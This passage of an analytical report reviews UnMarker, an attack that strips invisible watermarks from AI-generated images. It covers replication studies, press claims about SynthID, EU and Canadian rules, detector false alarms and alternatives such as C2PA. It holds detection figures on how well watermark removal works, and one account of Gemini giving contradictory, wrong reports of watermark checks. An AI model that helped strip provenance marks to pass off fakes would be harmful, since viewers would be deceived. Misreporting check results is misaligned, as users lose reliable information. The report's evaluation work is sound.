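Kassis and Hengartner tried to recover the watermark with diffusion purification. This defence is essentially a regeneration attack, so it would itself erase non-semantic marks. They therefore tried it only on StegaStamp and Tree-Ring, at half the strength of their regeneration attack.

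Even so, detection fell to 15% and 16%. Without UnMarker, even full-strength regeneration had barely affected detection of either scheme, so the noise alone can't explain the drop. Kassis and Hengartner think UnMarker's changes make it harder for the diffusion model to reconstruct the picture.

*UnMarker* did not test retraining the detector on attacked images, but concluded that it would fail because purification had. *DeMark* offers indirect evidence from tests of its own attack, where retraining on attacked images and a new sparse form of watermarking raised detection from 25% to 36% on average. This modest gain may not carry over to UnMarker or to semantic marks.

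### Tree-Ring tested again

Pleimling and colleagues repeated the Tree-Ring experiment in February 2026. They also tried two general-purpose image-editing models, one commercial and one with open weights, neither adapted for watermark removal. The commercial model's content filter rejected nine of the 100 pictures, leaving 91.

| Attack on Tree-Ring | Detected without a crop | Detected with a crop |
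|---|---|---|
| UnMarker, low-frequency stage only | 96% | 29% |
| UnMarker, both stages | 90% | 18% |
| Commercial image-editing model | 68% | 56% |
| Open-weight image-editing model | 79% | 60% |

This confirms both the original result and its dependence on cropping. With a crop, UnMarker did far better than both general-purpose models, but without one it did worse than either.

The full attack looks stronger in Pleimling and colleagues' study than in the original paper, with a detection rate of 18% instead of 40%, but their stricter threshold probably accounts for much of the difference. They allowed 1% false alarms instead of 2%, so the recovered noise had to be within 68.5 of the key instead of 71. The average score after the attack was 0.0140 in both studies. Many attacked images apparently end up so close to the threshold that a small change in it has a large effect on the detection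 rate.

The re-test is less favourable on image quality. Pleimling and colleagues used BRISQUE, which rates a picture without comparing it with an original and gives better pictures lower scores. Images put through only the low-frequency stage scored 8 without a crop and 16 with one. Adding the high-frequency stage raised the scores to 63 and 68. An attacker who knew that the mark was semantic could skip the high-frequency stage, but would otherwise have to accept the damage.

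Kassis and Hengartner, by contrast, say that the full attack preserves quality, and their LPIPS score for Tree-Ring is only 0.10. Fine noise might produce both results if it disturbs the statistics that BRISQUE relies on without changing what LPIPS measures. A study in which people rated the images would help settle this. Pleimling and colleagues ran such studies, but for a different kind of image protection.

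UnMarker kept the pictures closer to the marked versions than the editing models did. In one example, the original showed a white tiger wearing a crown, and the commercial model returned a visibly different picture of the same subject. This would matter to someone who had chosen a particular picture, but it might not matter to someone who wants any convincing image of the subject.

### Two watermarks in one image

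Pleimling and colleagues could not test StegaStamp because they had no access to its trained model. Iqbal tested it in November 2026, before combining it with HiDDeN. UnMarker's low-frequency stage reduced StegaStamp's bit accuracy from 100% to 58%, compared with 51% on unmarked images. The high-frequency stage reduced HiDDeN's bit accuracy from 100% to 56%, slightly below its accuracy on unmarked images. These averages are close to the original paper's, but Iqbal does not report detection rates, and StegaStamp's accuracy remained as high as 69% on some images.

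The two marks interfered with each other very little. With both in the same image, each decoder still read at least 98% of its bits, whichever mark was added first. Each stage of UnMarker alone left one mark readable, but running both stages weakened both marks.

Removing both marks altered the images more visibly than removing HiDDeN alone. The high-frequency stage added only about 0.01 on LPIPS, while the low-frequency stage added 0.08–0.15. But embedding StegaStamp had already changed the images by 0.12–0.18 before any attack.

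HiDDeN is also a poor choice for the second layer. A moderate blur defeated it in Kassis and Hengartner's tests, so an attacker might not need UnMarker's high-frequency stage. Accepting either mark as proof would also increase false alarms, since two independent detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of real photographs would together flag about 2%. Iqbal suggests trying other schemes, such as Stable Signature and Tree-Ring. Stable Signature would survive ordinary blurring and compression, but the high-frequency stage defeats it even without a crop.

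## Press coverage, SynthID and watermarking rules since July 2025

The University of Waterloo announced UnMarker on 23 July 2025, fourteen months after the paper first appeared online. It published the announcement under two headlines, *Watermarks cannot deter deepfakes* (2025) and *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*. News outlets covered it within a day, and some of the claims they repeated go beyond the paper.

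### How the press described the attack

The University of Waterloo said that attackers can remove "any" AI image watermark, even without knowing whether an image has one. The paper's evidence covers only seven schemes, and the detectors for two of them still recognised 40% and 43% of the attacked images. Later in the same statement, the university gave a success rate of "more than 50 per cent", which fits the results better than "any".

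The announcement also misdescribed the method. UnMarker changes frequencies across the whole range without searching for the watermark, but the announcement said it looks for unusual frequencies in an image and distorts them. *AI-generated image watermarks can be easily removed, say researchers* (2025), an article by the security company Malwarebytes, repeated this mistake but was more careful about the results, calling the tool "not perfect" and giving the 43% figure. It concluded that people can't trust a detector's results, which is true mainly of negative results.

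The Canadian Press interviewed Kassis for *Canadian researchers create tool to remove anti-deepfake watermarks from AI content* (2025), which the news site paNOW carried. Kassis said the tool needs "two minutes max" and returns an image "visually identical" to the marked one. The paper gives a limit of five minutes, and faster hardware or different settings might explain the difference. "Identical" is too strong, since UnMarker trims the image's borders and Iqbal saw distortion in some faces.

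In the interview, Kassis mainly argued that researchers and companies had "basically abandoned all other approaches" to deepfakes in favour of watermarking, and should step back and rethink the problem.

### Did UnMarker defeat SynthID?

SynthID is Google DeepMind's invisible watermark for AI-generated content. The university listed SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature among the systems on which UnMarker worked more than half the time. Several outlets repeated the claim, including TUN in *New Study Reveals Deepfakes Can Overcome AI Watermarking*. The paper tests Stable Signature but not SynthID, which Kassis and Hengartner mention only as background. The companies they asked for access to commercial systems never replied.

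Kassis gave a more specific figure to The Register, a technology news site, saying that UnMarker cut SynthID's detection rate from 100% to about 21%, according to a post by United Nations University. Neither that post nor the university's announcement gives the number of images tested, the version of SynthID or the false alarm rate, or explains how the researchers obtained the detector's results. Neither includes a response from Google.

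The 21% figure is plausible. Google designed SynthID to leave a picture looking the same, so it is a non-semantic watermark, and the paper reports detection rates of 0–31% for the five non-semantic schemes tested. Zhao and colleagues' proof also suggests that a sufficiently subtle mark can be removed with some loss of quality. But other researchers can't check or repeat a test without a description of it, so the figure is much weaker evidence than the results in the paper.

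### Google's account of SynthID's security

Three months after the announcement, Google DeepMind published a long description of the system, *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025). It reports that Google had by then marked more than ten billion images and video frames. SynthID adds the watermark after an image is generated, so Google can use the same watermark for all its generators, including future ones.

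They consider two main kinds of attacker. One wants to remove the watermark from an AI-generated image, and the other wants to forge it on an image that Google's tools did not make. They call perfect security "impossible" and aim instead to make black-box attacks too expensive to carry out at scale.

UnMarker may be compatible with Google's goal even if the 21% figure is right, because that goal concerns the total number of images that lose their marks. At five minutes per image, one processor would need about 95,000 years to attack ten billion images. Kassis and Hengartner are concerned with whether a determined faker can succeed, and someone who wants to fake a single photograph of a politician only has to attack one image.

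The test results in *SynthID-Image* don't settle the matter either. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version for partner companies, on 30 common edits such as cropping, compression and colour filters. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it recognised 99.98% of marked images after edits of random strength and 99.72% after the harshest ones. StegaStamp's rates were lower, at about 72% and 67%, mostly because it failed when an edit changed the picture's geometry.

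These were ordinary edits, not attempts to defeat the detector. Stable Signature survived every realistic edit in Kassis and Hengartner's tests, but UnMarker reduced its detection rate to 4%. Gowal and colleagues made SynthID robust to some weak regeneration attacks, but their main results don't include detection rates for UnMarker or similar attacks.

They also explain that Google can respond to a new attack by updating the detector at any time, but it can't change the watermark in images that people have already downloaded. A better detector might recover any traces of the mark that an attack leaves. If the attack erases the mark completely, only a new watermark would help, and only for new images.

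A second dispute began in April 2026, when a developer claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID. AI Directory reports that the developer claimed to be able to weaken the watermark in some images and insert it into others. Google told The Verge that it was "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks". Both claims could be true, because a tool could weaken the watermark in some images without systematically removing it. Neither side had offered a rigorous third-party test, according to AI Productivity's *Google Disputes Claim That Its SynthID AI Watermark Was Reverse-Engineered*.

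Three months later, Ars Technica took a view closer to Google's in *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026), although it added in the same headline that SynthID "doesn't solve AI misinformation".

### What governments asked for

Governments were already relying on watermarks before UnMarker. At a White House event in 2023, companies including OpenAI, Meta, Google and Amazon promised to adopt mechanisms such as watermarking to identify AI-generated content. In its voluntary code of the same year, Canada asks developers for a "reliable and freely available" way to detect what their systems generate, such as watermarking, paNOW reported.

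Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make AI output "detectable as artificially generated" (quoted in Goedecke (2026), *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*). The marking must be robust and reliable only as far as this is technically feasible. The existence of an attack like UnMarker therefore probably doesn't put a provider in breach, though it could affect what regulators regard as feasible.

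The Act's transparency duties, which also require clear labels on deepfakes, apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code, which the Commission published on 10 June, is voluntary and has separate parts for companies that provide AI systems and those that use them. In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), the law firm Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance.

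Later that summer, Anthropic announced that it would watermark text from its Claude models to satisfy the EU, as Scott reported in *Anthropic*. The demand that August was for tools to remove watermarks from text, not images.

### Wider adoption and a public detector

Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026). In a statement quoted in Talk Android's *It's official*, Google also named OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs as companies adding SynthID to a growing share of their output. Romero (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that Google opened its SynthID detector to the public worldwide on 7 October, with support for Apple's models to follow "soon". The detector already covered media from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, according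 to Voss's *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (2026).

When several large companies adopt a watermark, a shared detector becomes much more useful because one check covers more of the images in circulation. One successful attack could also affect all of those companies if they use the same or similar versions of the watermark.

Opening the detector also helps attackers, because they can test each attacked image and publish only one that evades detection. If 57% of attacked images evade the detector, as those watermarked with StegaStamp did in the paper, an attacker who keeps trying with new images would need fewer than two attempts on average. Attackers could also adjust an image based on the detector's results, though Google can slow such attacks by limiting how often each person queries it.

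Canada's code asks for free detection, and Goedecke finds a similar requirement in the second commitment of the EU's code. Public access makes a detector easier to attack, but a detector that only a few trusted companies can use doesn't help a journalist or voter who wants to check a picture.

### Labelling most images and catching deceivers

Kassis thinks defences against deepfakes should not be based on watermarking. Supporters of watermarking answer that most people who share AI-generated images don't try to disguise them, so watermarks can still label the great majority of these images.

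Both can be right about the same system. Suppose a provider releases 1,000 watermarked images and attackers run UnMarker on ten of them. If the detector recognises all 990 of the others and 43% of the attacked ones (4.3 on average), its overall detection rate is 99.4%. Yet it misses an average of 5.7 of the ten attacked images, whose makers cared most about hiding their origin. Even if it missed all ten, the overall rate would fall only to 99.0%, so a provider's overall detection rate is almost no guide to whether its watermark stops people determined to deceive.

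Some people who spread false images don't remove the watermark. In July 2026 an image of US Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely online until the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID mark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The mark had survived screenshots on several platforms, The Next Web reported in *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. The British charity Full Fact also found a SynthID mark in a picture that people had wrongly shared as a photograph of a march in May. Its article, *Image of crowd doesn't show last weekend's Unite the Kingdom march*, also pointed out that the image had been online since February.

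These cases support the defenders more than Kassis's remarks suggest, because both images were misleading and the watermark helped expose them. But they are a biased sample. If someone had removed the watermark from a fake, the same check would have found nothing, and the fake would not appear in a list of SynthID's successes.

Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that in August 2026 Google began letting users turn off the visible mark on its AI-generated content while keeping the invisible one. People scrolling past an image without the visible mark won't know where it came from unless the platform reads the invisible one and labels the image.

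### What a missing mark means

A SynthID detector looks for SynthID's watermark, not for signs of AI generation, as the Australian research centre ADM+S explains. An image without the watermark could be a real photograph. It could also come from a company that doesn't use SynthID or from a generator that someone runs on their own computer without watermarking, or someone could have removed its watermark.

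The easiest way to fake an image is often to use an open-source generator that adds no watermark, which avoids the need for UnMarker and the distortion it causes. The attack matters most when a commercial service makes a more convincing image than the open generators can, or when someone wants to pass off a particular watermarked image as real. Neither better watermarks nor private detectors would solve the problem of open generators.

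Unmarked generators also make negative results less informative than the paper's tests imply. Suppose half of a set of suspicious images are fake, and all the fakes came from generators without a watermark. After a negative result, the chance that an image is fake is still about 50%. Users may not realise this. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, worries that watermarks and detectors will create false confidence in content they seem to authenticate.

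### False alarms and forged marks

Positive results can also be wrong. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) asked Google's Gemini chatbot about a doctored photograph the White House had posted. Gemini first answered that the image contained signs of Google's AI tools, but in a third test answered that Google's AI had not made it. In July Lead Stories, a fact-checking site, got contradictory answers about one video file. In *Warning*, Schenk (2026) found both false positives and false negatives and thought the chatbot was mixing up results within a conversation. If so, Gemini misreported the result, and the watermark and its detector may have worked correctly.

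Two weeks after the public launch, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's tool had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the detector.

Voss says the detector receives more than a million requests a day. If all of those images were unmarked photographs, the 0.1% false alarm rate in Google DeepMind's tests would mean about 1,000 false flags a day. Google may use a stricter threshold in practice, and many of the images people check will have a watermark, so the real number could be much lower.

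A correct positive result can mislead too, because the watermark shows only that one of the participating AI tools made or edited the image. Someone may have used the tool to invent the whole scene or to change one corner of a real photograph. Voss reports that SynthID can identify the watermarked regions of a partly edited image, which would help distinguish these cases.

If people can forge SynthID's watermark on genuine photographs, they can make evidence of real events look AI-generated. The developer in the April dispute claimed to be able to add the mark. To make forgery harder, Gowal and colleagues trained SynthID to produce a different pattern for each image, so that a mark copied from one picture should not work on another. UnMarker doesn't forge marks, but making a detector accept fainter traces of a watermark to catch attacked images could also make it easier to fool with a forged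 one.

### Signed metadata and stored fingerprints

Signed provenance metadata can support the claim that a photograph is genuine, which an AI watermark can't do. Under the C2PA standard, a camera, editing program or image generator attaches a cryptographically signed record of the file's origin. Anyone can then check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

However, platforms often strip C2PA metadata by accident, and Gowal and colleagues note that anyone can remove it on purpose. Removing it therefore takes much less skill than defeating a watermark. Its absence proves nothing, because most ordinary photographs have no C2PA metadata. A valid signature shows that the metadata came from the signer, but the scene could still have been staged.

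Signed records can expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. The human rights group WITNESS, whose report Techdirt discussed in August 2026, gives the example of a documentary maker who wants to secretly pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters. Her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. If the software adds those details to the record, the footage could identify her.

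Gowal and colleagues therefore see watermarks as one tool among several, and they describe a third, fingerprinting, that might work against UnMarker. A provider can store a short numerical description of how each generated image looks, then search these fingerprints for close matches to a suspicious image. Because UnMarker tries to keep the picture looking the same, the search might still find an image that has lost its watermark. But false matches become more common as the collection grows, and storage costs may force providers to delete older fingerprints.
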